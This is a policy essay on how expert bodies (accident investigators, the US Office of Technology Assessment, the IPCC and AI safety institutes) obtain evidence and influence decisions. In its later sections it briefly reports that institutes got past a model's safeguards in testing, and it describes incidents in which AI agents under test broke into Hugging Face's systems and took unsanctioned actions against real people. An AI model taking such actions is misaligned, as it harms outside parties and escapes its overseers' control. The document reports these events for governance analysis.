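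Preserving records may be as important as the subpoena, given what happened with the door plug. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies the evidence that investigators would need: logs of the agent's actions, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Developers would have to preserve this evidence before anyone knew of an incident. Investigators would probably also need the exact version of the model to rerun the events. Even with all this, the methods for analysing incidents are immature. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety and warns that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

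*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate, as they are in aviation, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. This is a reason not to have an AI safety institute investigate accidents. The institute might lose its next chance to test a developer's model if it had to blame that developer for an accident, and it might have to investigate its own mistake if it had tested the model beforehand.

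*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring AI companies to make the security changes that a government agency recommends after an incident, which would make the agency a regulator. A more modest option is to copy the 90-day rule and require developers to say publicly whether they will follow each recommendation, and why. That would expose refusals, but the United States has no AI regulator comparable to the FAA that could overrule them.

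## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Unlike accident investigators, who tell companies and regulators what to fix, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised only the US Congress. It stopped making recommendations after its first study. Any influence it had on industry came through the laws and budgets Congress passed. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, although even some people who wanted to close it said its work was good.

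### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s the federal government was spending heavily on space and weapons research, and many of the experts who could judge the spending worked for the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a senator who complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. In 1972 Representative Charles Mosher told the House that the executive agencies' expertise left Congress "outmanned and outgunned".

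Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to get "early indications" of the good and bad effects of technologies. Some members had objected that existing congressional agencies could do the job more cheaply. Others had feared that technology assessment would become "technology arrestment", a way to hold back new products. OTA began work in 1974.

A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA, and each party held three of the six seats from each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. When all 12 members voted, a majority was seven votes, so neither party could set policy or issue a subpoena alone.

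The board never used its subpoena power. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, says in the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that many board members chaired powerful committees and probably thought a subpoena from OTA would be an overreach. If a federal agency was reluctant to share data, OTA could ask one of these chairs for help, and the chair's committee could issue a subpoena if necessary. Federal agencies also had a legal duty to give OTA information on request. The board's unused subpoena power is therefore poor evidence that OTA could rely on goodwill to get information.

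Unlike an AI safety institute, OTA could not legally run laboratories or test facilities, so it had to work from other people's data.

### From request to report

A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board and the director could also start studies, but ordinary members of Congress could not. OTA received many more requests than it could accept.

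OTA's staff then set up an advisory panel that included experts and interested parties who disagreed with each other. They hired contractors for specialised work, wrote a draft, sent it to outside reviewers and published the result. In the early years contractors wrote some of the reports, but congressional staff found these too technical, so OTA's staff took over the writing.

The main reports took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages. Blair recalls that OTA condensed them into one-page "Senator-sized summaries". After publication, both parties could ask the analysts questions. For example, when Congress was debating clean air legislation in the late 1980s, the analysts modelled how particular provisions would affect particular states.

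OTA's first assessment recommended a policy, and Blair thinks the office soon recognised that making a recommendation had been a mistake. Later reports set out several options and the likely consequences of each. A report on air pollution might estimate what a cut in emissions would cost, but leave members of Congress to decide whether cleaner air was worth the money. The IPCC avoids prescribing policy for similar reasons.

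This approach still involved value judgements. A critic quoted by the Congressional Research Service argued that OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because someone had to choose which options and consequences to study. For example, a report that counted the cost to power companies but not to hospitals would favour one side even if it recommended nothing.

OTA was small. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. In its last decade it could employ up to 143 permanent staff, and contractors brought the total to around 200. It produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

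### Studies said to have changed decisions

**Lie detectors.** In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to test many more federal employees with polygraphs, including for routine security screening. The Democratic chairman and the senior Republican of a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether the tests worked. The office's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* addressed only that question, not privacy or ethics. It found some evidence that polygraphs detected lies better than chance in investigations of a specific crime, though with substantial error rates. It found no adequate evidence that they worked for screening employees.

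Five years later Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stops most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants. OTA's finding supported the act, which changed what many companies did. But the House committee had asked OTA about government employees, and the act exempts government. In the mid-1980s Congress had even let the Pentagon begin a limited programme of polygraph screening.

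Senator Edward Kennedy submitted the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' report on the bill, *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988). He had chaired OTA's board and very likely knew the study. Trade unions and civil liberties groups were also campaigning for the ban. OTA probably gave them a better argument, but they might have won without it.

**Missile defence.** In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. The next year OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became Secretary of Defense. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to base national policy on.

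The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA's director had three outside analysts review it, and they praised it and advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence and that the paper disclosed sensitive information. OTA published two more critical reports, in 1985 and 1988.

Congress kept giving the programme billions of dollars, though less than Reagan asked for. Many other physicists were making similar criticisms, and Congress was under pressure to reduce the budget deficit, so it is impossible to say how much OTA contributed to the decision to cut his requests.

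**Social Security computers.** In the 1995 debate over closing OTA, Senator Chuck Grassley said its study of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration had saved $368 million. A letter from House members, *FY26 OTA Final Letter* (2025), repeats the claim as "over $350 million". The claim is hard to check because Grassley did not say which study he meant, and the Social Security Administration's *Reports by OTA* lists two.

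The first study, OTA's *The Social Security Administration and Information Technology* (1986), examined a large modernisation plan. If Grassley meant this one, OTA should share the credit with GAO, Congress's auditor. Two months earlier, GAO's *ADP Acquisitions* (1986) had found that the Social Security Administration had not justified $343 million of computer purchases. The second study, from 1994, may have had a more direct effect on spending, because the House Appropriations Committee had asked for it. In either case, cancelling a purchase saves money only if the agency does not have to buy the same thing later.

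**Synthetic fuels and vaccines.** Grassley's largest claim was that OTA's warnings had helped to save $60 billion on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress had created in 1980 to subsidise fuel made from coal and shale. Congress voted to close the corporation in 1985. By then oil prices had fallen, which greatly weakened the case for synthetic fuel regardless of OTA's warnings. Even a small share of the credit would have made OTA good value, since 1% of $60 billion would have paid for 28 years of its work at its peak budget. But that assumes Congress would otherwise have spent the money.

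The causal link is stronger for a less famous study, because Congress acted soon after it and on the question OTA had examined. In 1979 OTA studied vaccination against pneumococcal pneumonia. Grassley said its work showed that Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, would save money by paying for the vaccine. Congress added the vaccine to Medicare in 1980.

**Electricity.** Blair's best example of influence on an industry is an OTA study of competition among power companies. Many utilities told Representative John Dingell, who chaired the committee responsible for energy, that the industry would fall apart if Congress allowed more competition. OTA found that competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully, and in 1992 Congress opened the wholesale power market further.

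Blair ran OTA's energy programme, so he is judging his own office's work. Still, his account fits Haas's theory that experts have the most influence when leaders are uncertain. The utilities had made a technical claim, and Dingell had someone outside the industry who could check it.

### Why Congress closed it

In November 1994 the Republicans won control of the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut wasteful spending and reduce committee staff by a third. Graves and Schuman (2020) argue in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to abolish one of Congress's own agencies to give his party the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. OTA accounted for about 1% of the legislative branch's budget.

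At a House hearing in April 1995, a witness from the Heritage Foundation called for OTA's abolition, though he said it did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, also praised OTA's staff but said that other agencies did the same work. A proposal to move a smaller OTA into the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress, nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress opposed it. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

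Closing OTA appealed to Republican leaders because they could say they had eliminated an entire agency. Their wish to cut spending does not explain why they chose OTA, since GAO lost nearly 900 staff between 1994 and 1996, which must have saved far more money.

Some writers blame partisan resentment for OTA's closure. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, says OTA's success "infuriated the conservative movement". There is some evidence for this. Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted" in 1988, and Gingrich described its staff as mostly liberal Democrats. But the Republican senators Grassley and Ted Stevens defended OTA in 1995, while the Democrat Harry Reid called it "a luxury" the country could not afford. Blair, who has an obvious interest in defending OTA's neutrality, thinks the missile defence dispute was not the main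 cause. The politicians' public statements cannot settle the matter, because one with a grudge would probably have talked about the budget anyway.

OTA's slowness also made it easier for Congress to give up the agency. A House term lasts two years, so a report that took 18 months could easily miss the vote it was meant to inform. A former chairman of the House science committee said too many reports had arrived well after the decisions had been made. But Congress still commissions studies from the National Academies, which also take about 18 months on average.

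The best explanation for why Congress chose to cut OTA is that too few members had a reason to defend it. Committee chairs had requested most of its studies, and all of them lost those posts when party control changed in January 1995. Many other members were new and had never used OTA. The House did not formally appoint its six members to OTA's board that year, which left the board with only its senators.

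OTA had more requests than it could handle, but they came from a small group of people. When OTA closed, many of them had just lost the positions that allowed them to make requests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) is therefore not quite right to conclude that OTA closed for "a lack of demand".

### Successors and failed revivals

Congress first turned to the National Academies, asking them for 59 reports in 1997 and 1998, up from about 22 in a typical two-year Congress. The number returned to its old level within a few years.

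GAO then took over part of OTA's role. It published a trial assessment of biometrics for border security in 2002 and 15 more assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it opened an office for science and technology assessment and planned to expand it from 49 staff to as many as 140. Critics said that GAO had an audit culture and that its reports offered fewer policy options than OTA's had.

GAO's funding is not secure either. In June 2025, the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's budget, according to *OTA*, a page by CSRL, a group that wants OTA back. Congress did not enact the cut.

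Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could restart the office simply by funding it. Members have repeatedly tried to do this. In 2016 the House rejected $2.5 million for the office by 179 votes to 223. In 2019 it approved $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again, as Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported.

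Republican distrust of OTA may explain these failures to revive it better than it explains the closure. According to a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, the most significant reason Republicans opposed reviving OTA was the belief that it had been biased. However, the Congressional Research Service lists no attempts from 2009 or 2010, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. Restoring OTA seems to have been a low priority for most members of both parties.

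Four Democrats and one Republican introduced the latest bill on 29 October 2026. In Rep. Don Beyer's press release *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), the sponsors argue that Congress needs its own experts on technologies such as AI. One of them, Sean Casten, says he can judge energy technologies himself but lacks comparable expertise in cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) adds that AI companies' lobbyists are offering Congress draft bills, which few congressional staff have the technical knowledge to assess.

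*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office proposed in a 2026 bill would have to answer questions within two weeks, which responds to the complaint about slowness. A similar bill in 2019 would also have let any member request a study, which might have given the office more defenders. But the 2026 bill specifies no funding, and its sponsors had only about two months to pass it before the congressional term ended.

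The *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026), from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), instead proposes writing GAO's technology office into law. This would avoid the cost of starting a new agency, but the office would still have to compete with GAO's audits for money and attention.

### Did neutrality protect OTA?

OTA's early years show the danger of appearing partisan. By 1977 a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Kennedy of taking over the office, and some board members had their own aides working inside it. The founding director resigned, the board's Republican vice chair quit, and Congress cut OTA's budget.

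The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep OTA out of party disputes. In the 1980s OTA survived six years of a Republican Senate and a conflict with a popular president over missile defence. A more partisan office might well have closed then.

By 1995, however, OTA's reputation for neutrality was not enough to protect it. Both sides in a debate could cite the same OTA report, so neither party depended on the office to win arguments. Because OTA did not recommend policies, its supporters also had difficulty crediting it with specific laws. Its critics could praise its work and still vote to close it without hurting themselves politically.

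The survival of Congress's other support agencies in 1995 suggests that neutrality was not what left OTA without defenders. GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office are all nonpartisan too, and the last two also avoid recommending policies. Size does not explain the difference either, since the budget office had 218 staff in 1994, about as many as OTA had with its contractors.

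The surviving agencies were harder to do without. Any member could ask the Congressional Research Service a question, and Congress needed the budget office's cost estimates to pass its bills, but most members could do their jobs without reading an OTA report. Four agencies are too few to prove the point, but they suggest that OTA's problem was that few people relied on it, and that taking sides would not have solved this for long. If one party had defended OTA as an ally, the other would have had a reason to close it the next time it won control of Congress.

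An AI safety institute could have the same problem if its main users are a few ministers or White House officials, who may leave office together. The US institute is already under political pressure. It would be harder to close if federal purchasing officers needed its test results before they could buy a model, or if legislators from both parties regularly asked it questions.

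## The IPCC: how scientific assessments enter treaties and national policy

Like the OTA, the IPCC assesses other people's research and leaves the choice of policy to politicians. The OTA wrote for one legislature, but the IPCC writes for nearly 200 governments, which also agree on the wording of its main conclusions. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. It can affect industry only through treaties, national laws and courts.

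### How a report is made

In each cycle the IPCC produces three main reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (ways to limit climate change), followed by a synthesis. Work on a report starts when experts meet to draft an outline. Under the IPCC (2013) rules, member governments then decide whether to have the report, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected leaders of each working group choose among them. The IPCC does not pay the authors, and most of them also have a university or research job.

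IPCC authors assess published studies and do no new research. They say how confident they are in each finding and must describe opposing views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and then governments and experts review the second. The IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' answers. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and dealt with about 78,000 comments.

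Governments "accept" the finished chapters without discussing the text in detail, but they approve the summary for policymakers line by line, in a session that usually lasts a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes these sessions from participants' accounts and from observation of IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022. Delegates propose changes to a sentence, and the authors say whether the new wording still fits the evidence. If the disagreement continues, the chair sends the objectors to an informal huddle or a formal side meeting. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If no compromise is possible, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

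The authors also have some bargaining power, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments changed a finding without the authors' consent. Delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report, but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

### What approval buys and what it costs

Governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have approved. In 2009 the IPCC's chair told a UN summit that all the world's governments had approved its latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Diplomats generally expect no country to reopen an approved finding in the climate negotiations. De Pryck adds that most government comments make the summary clearer, though some are politically motivated.

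Approval does not oblige a government to act on the findings, or even to endorse them. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes state that this did not mean it endorsed everything in it. At that year's UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision "welcoming" the report, because others might use it to demand stricter action. They objected to the verb in the decision rather than to the findings, which suggests that approval did constrain them somewhat. But governments can also leave, and in January 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw from both the IPCC and the UN climate convention.

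Government approval also leads to cautious wording. In 2014 governments fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, and over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had worked. Both mattered for the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement in 2015. Some authors complained that policymakers had ended up writing the summary that was meant to inform them.

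The process is also slow. A cycle takes six or seven years, and in the current one governments have been unable to agree when the three main reports should appear. The October meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to fail to settle this, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some countries want all three reports in 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in asking for the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. Varadhan warns in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (2026) that countries may have to decide their next steps without an agreed view on questions such as whether some warming is reversible.

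The countries asking for more time have a reasonable argument as well as a possible interest in delay. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC did not select authors until August 2025 and that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Even the two fastest schedules under discussion would have delivered only one of the three reports by then.

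The IPCC also nearly ran out of authority to spend money. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off deciding the schedule for the reports until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so the countries that wanted a slower schedule have probably got one by default. The IPCC's consensus rule makes its findings hard to disown, but it also lets a few governments delay them.

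### The 1990 report and the climate convention

The IPCC's first assessment, published in August 1990, is the usual example of its influence. That December, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention, which governments signed in June 1992. This sequence is consistent with the view that governments were responding to scientists' warnings.

However, governments were already considering a treaty when they asked for the report. The IPCC's original mandate, quoted in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), included proposing elements for "a possible future international convention on climate". The report probably still made it easier to start the talks, since it gave every delegation the same account of the problem.

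The assessment also had little effect on what the treaty required, so at most it set the agenda. The scientists calculated that stabilising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at its 1990 level would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60%, but the convention gave developed countries only a non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000.

### The 2018 report and net-zero targets

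The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that some credit the IPCC's fifth assessment, from 2013 and 2014, with informing this goal. In Paris, governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C. *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, published in October 2018, found that limiting warming to that level with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions to net zero by around 2050. At net zero, people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.

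Net-zero targets then spread from about 16% of the world economy in mid-2019 to about 90% by late 2021. Britain's target is the best documented. A week after the IPCC published the report, the government asked its statutory climate advisers whether to tighten its existing target, an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. In May 2019 the advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law the next month.

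Even here, the report mostly affected when governments adopted targets and which date they chose. The British minister responsible had said in April 2018, six months before publication, that she would ask for this advice once the report came out. The Paris Agreement already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and Sweden had adopted a net-zero law in 2017. School strikes, cheaper solar power and Britain's preparations to host the 2021 climate conference also pushed governments towards targets. Without the report, many would probably have adopted similar targets later, or with a range of dates.

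### Rules for counting emissions

The IPCC comes closest to binding influence through its manuals for estimating emissions. Countries cannot measure most of their emissions directly, so they multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor. If a country has one million dairy cows and the manual's default factor is 100 kilograms of methane per cow per year, the country reports 100,000 tonnes of methane for that year. A country with better data can use its own factor or a detailed model.

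Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, in the text published by the UK government, requires each country to report its emissions using methods "accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change". The detailed rules came three years later, in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). The UNFCCC is the UN climate convention, and the operative words are:

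> Each Party shall use the 2006 IPCC Guidelines

Countries' obligations incorporate the IPCC's guidelines by reference. Countries do not have to use a later version until they have agreed to it together, so the IPCC cannot change their obligations by publishing a new one.

Countries may depart from the guidelines by using national methods that suit their circumstances better, if they explain them. Developing countries that lack the capacity to meet certain requirements can use easier ones, and they decide for themselves whether they qualify. The poorest countries and small island states may report at their discretion. The rule is legally binding, but there is almost no penalty for breaking it. Experts review the reports, but the system is meant to be "non-punitive", so a country that counts its emissions badly can expect advice and some embarrassment.

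Technical choices in the counting rules can have large effects. To add methane to its carbon dioxide total, a country has to convert it into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The UNFCCC (2013) decided that developed countries must use IPCC values based on warming over 100 years, and the Paris rules use the same period. At the value now in use, the cows' 100,000 tonnes of methane count as 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, the figure would be more than eight million, because methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down quickly. A country with many cattle therefore reports much lower emissions under the 100-year rule than it would under a 20-year rule.

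The IPCC's methods also reach companies through the European Union's carbon market, which makes power stations and factories pay for what they emit. The market's rules list IPCC default factors that operators can use to calculate their emissions. Governments probably accepted the IPCC's methods so readily because they needed a common way to count emissions and because adopting one required little of them, since a country can follow the guidelines fully even if its emissions rise.

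### Following one number from a chapter to a coal plant

Several researchers have tried to track the IPCC's influence more systematically. *Politics of approval* describes how approved sentences and figures enter ministers' speeches, the media and government reports, and from there enter negotiations. De Pryck finds that countries have trouble agreeing on which conclusions to use in treaty decisions, even after approving them all.

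Citation counts give a rough idea of how little research reaches policymakers directly. *Policy documents as sources for measuring societal impact* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Marx, 2016) searched policy documents for mentions of 191,276 publications on climate change and found at least one mention for only 1.2% of them. The database covered a limited set of policy documents, so the true share was higher. The result is consistent with officials relying on summaries such as the IPCC's, but it doesn't test whether they do. Citations also can't show whether a publication changed an official's decision or was cited only after the decision had been made.

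In 2007 an IPCC chapter reported that, in scenarios with an ambitious limit on greenhouse gases, developed countries would cut their emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020. At a conference in Bali that December, the European Union wanted to include this range in the text that would guide the next negotiations. The United States objected, and the compromise was a footnote citing the relevant pages of the IPCC report. In 2010 the members of the Kyoto Protocol repeated the range in a decision, but by most estimates the developed countries' pledges added up to a cut of less than 20%.

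The range then acquired legal force, which none of the negotiators had planned. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, sued its government for doing too little about climate change. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut national emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020. The court based the duty to act on human rights law and took the minimum cut from the IPCC's range, which governments had repeatedly recognised in their own decisions. To help comply, the Netherlands passed a law that closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, about five years early.

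This is an unusually clear path from an IPCC finding to a company's conduct, but it took 12 years and needed a willing court. The range came from a chapter, not from the summary that governments had approved line by line, so the approval procedure doesn't fully explain its influence. Governments had also later cited the range themselves, which helped. De Pryck notes that civil society groups increasingly use the approved summaries as legal evidence, but one Dutch case doesn't establish how often this works.

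### What the path of emissions can show

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly two-thirds between 1990 and 2025, from about 23 billion tonnes a year to about 38 billion. Governments had a clear warning by 1990 and have received five more full assessments since, so authoritative assessments are not sufficient to solve a problem of this kind.

The IPCC may still have limited the rise in emissions. Emissions also depend on population, economic growth and energy prices, and most of the increase came from countries that were becoming less poor, above all China. If emissions would have reached, to use an invented figure, 45 billion tonnes a year by 2025 without any climate policy, then policy prevented seven billion tonnes a year, and some unknown part of that was due to the IPCC. Nobody can observe the real figure. Researchers also can't compare countries that received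 the reports with countries that did not, because every country received them.

The IPCC is badly placed to settle the matter. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that the IPCC will struggle to judge past climate policies because representatives of the governments responsible for them sign off its reports. It would also have to assess forecasts it promoted in earlier reports. The 2014 fight over the Kyoto paragraph supports this argument.

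### Two scientific panels for AI

Governments have created two bodies for AI that borrow from the IPCC. One, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, AISI provides its secretariat, and about 30 countries nominate experts to an advisory panel. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

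The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs. The panel released its first report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for a new UN dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel's central warning, given on its web page *Preliminary Report*, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for a second dialogue in May 2027.

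| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reports | Every six or seven years | About once a year | Once a year |
| Faster products | Special reports, which take two years or more | Short updates | Thematic briefs |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Comment through the advisory panel | No line-by-line approval |
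| Power to demand company data | None | None | None |

Both AI bodies are much faster than the IPCC. In September 2026 the UN panel published an advance, unedited version of a brief on an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. The panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

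A yearly report may still be slow for AI. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) gives the panel's estimate that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows threefold to eightfold between annual reports. The first International AI Safety Report had this problem. OpenAI announced strong results from its o3 model after the authors had finished writing, and Bengio had to add a note about them.

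Access to evidence is a harder problem. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but a few companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models, such as training methods, internal tests and records of incidents. The two AI bodies mainly review what companies, institutes and academics have chosen to publish. Four of the UN panel's members work mainly at large US technology companies. They may understand unpublished work better than the other members do, but their employers have an interest in the conclusions.

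There is little sign so far that either body has changed a decision. The most likely case is in California, where an expert group commissioned by the governor cited the International AI Safety Report in June 2025. Its advice then helped shape SB 53, the state's frontier model law. But one citation among many is weak evidence of influence, and the legislature had been debating similar rules since 2024. No government appears to have traced a law to the UN panel's work, which is unsurprising because the panel published its first report only five months ago.

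### The argument over an "IPCC for AI"

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was an early supporter of an IPCC for AI. In 2023 he proposed an "independent, expert-led body" to inform governments, as quoted in a Fox News opinion piece that argues against the proposal. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a similar "Commission on Frontier AI", which would assess, for example, which AI capabilities are dangerous and how regulation affects innovation.

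Such a body could give most countries another source of information about AI. They have no AI safety institute and could not afford a good one, so they depend on what companies and a few rich governments tell them. A shared assessment could also help negotiators agree on the facts, leaving them more time to decide what to do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who argue that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. This is plausible, but the climate record shows that shared understanding does not guarantee progress. Pouget and Dennis recommend several complementary reports by different groups, and coverage of AI's benefits as well as its risks, to keep more countries interested.

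Some supporters overstate the IPCC's effect. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* credits it with having materially improved climate outcomes and mentions its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, but the prize shows esteem for the IPCC rather than an effect on the climate. The paper's better point is that AI researchers have had little practice in reaching consensus, because until recently not much depended on it. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, run pilot projects.

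Opponents disagree about what would go wrong. *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the idea a "historic mistake" and points to criticism of the IPCC's own assessments. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried instead that such a panel would understate risk. They thought that the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to governments that preferred low estimates, and that AI developers and their home countries would have the same incentive. They also wanted a neutral body to collect incident reports and other data continuously, which a panel that reviews published research would not do.

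Trying to be neutral can also lead a panel to leave out something important. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the UN panel defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. He fears that policies based on this definition will overlook developers' responsibility. He acknowledges that the panel says elsewhere in its report that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, so the omission may do less damage than he suggests.

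The UN panel's founders tried to avoid political pressure by giving governments no control over the text. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say in running the panel, and richer countries resisted. Because governments don't have to agree to the text, the panel can publish an uncomfortable finding within weeks, but any government can ignore that finding without contradicting itself. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, has even less reason than others to feel bound by the findings because it voted against the panel's membership.

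An AI panel could have more practical influence by modelling its work on the IPCC's manuals rather than its summaries. It could write a standard method for counting AI incidents or reporting the results of dangerous-capability tests, and a treaty or national law could later require its use. Governments might accept a method more easily than a disputed judgement about risk, as they did with emissions. Companies would hold most of the data, so the law would also have to make them report it.

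## What AI safety institutes have obtained by consent, 2023 to 2026

AI safety institutes also depend on companies for their evidence, and so far have had to ask for it. The leading developers have mostly agreed, and have fixed some of the faults the testers found. But in September 2026 the White House asked two American developers to withhold new models from AISI, and Britain had no legal power to obtain them.

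### Access from 2023 to mid-2026

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Some did not follow through. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee complained that Britain's new AI safety institute had been unable to test some developers' models, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name the developers that had not submitted their models, according to Wired-Gov. Naming them would have let the public hold the refusal against them.

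In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It and the British institute then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The o1 model solved 45% of the US institute's cyberattack tasks, while the best older model in the comparison solved 35%.

Both institutes also got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards, and published this result in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The agreements gave the institutes early access to models but no way to delay a release.

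The institutes can test open-weight models without consent because anyone can download and run them. In September 2025 the US institute published tests of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, much as IIHS can buy a car from a dealer and crash it. But such tests come after release, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Developers that cooperate can give an institute much more access than a customer gets. AISI tests models for cyberattack skills with some safety filters disabled and a connection to the open internet, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of the runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about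 an hour of discovering it. The institute published an account a week later.

An accident like this could have made developers lose trust in AISI, but it did not end the cooperation. AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model about a month later.

### The September 2026 dispute

By the summer of 2026, a developer's consent was reportedly no longer always enough to give an organisation access to its newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had started choosing which organisations could use them. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

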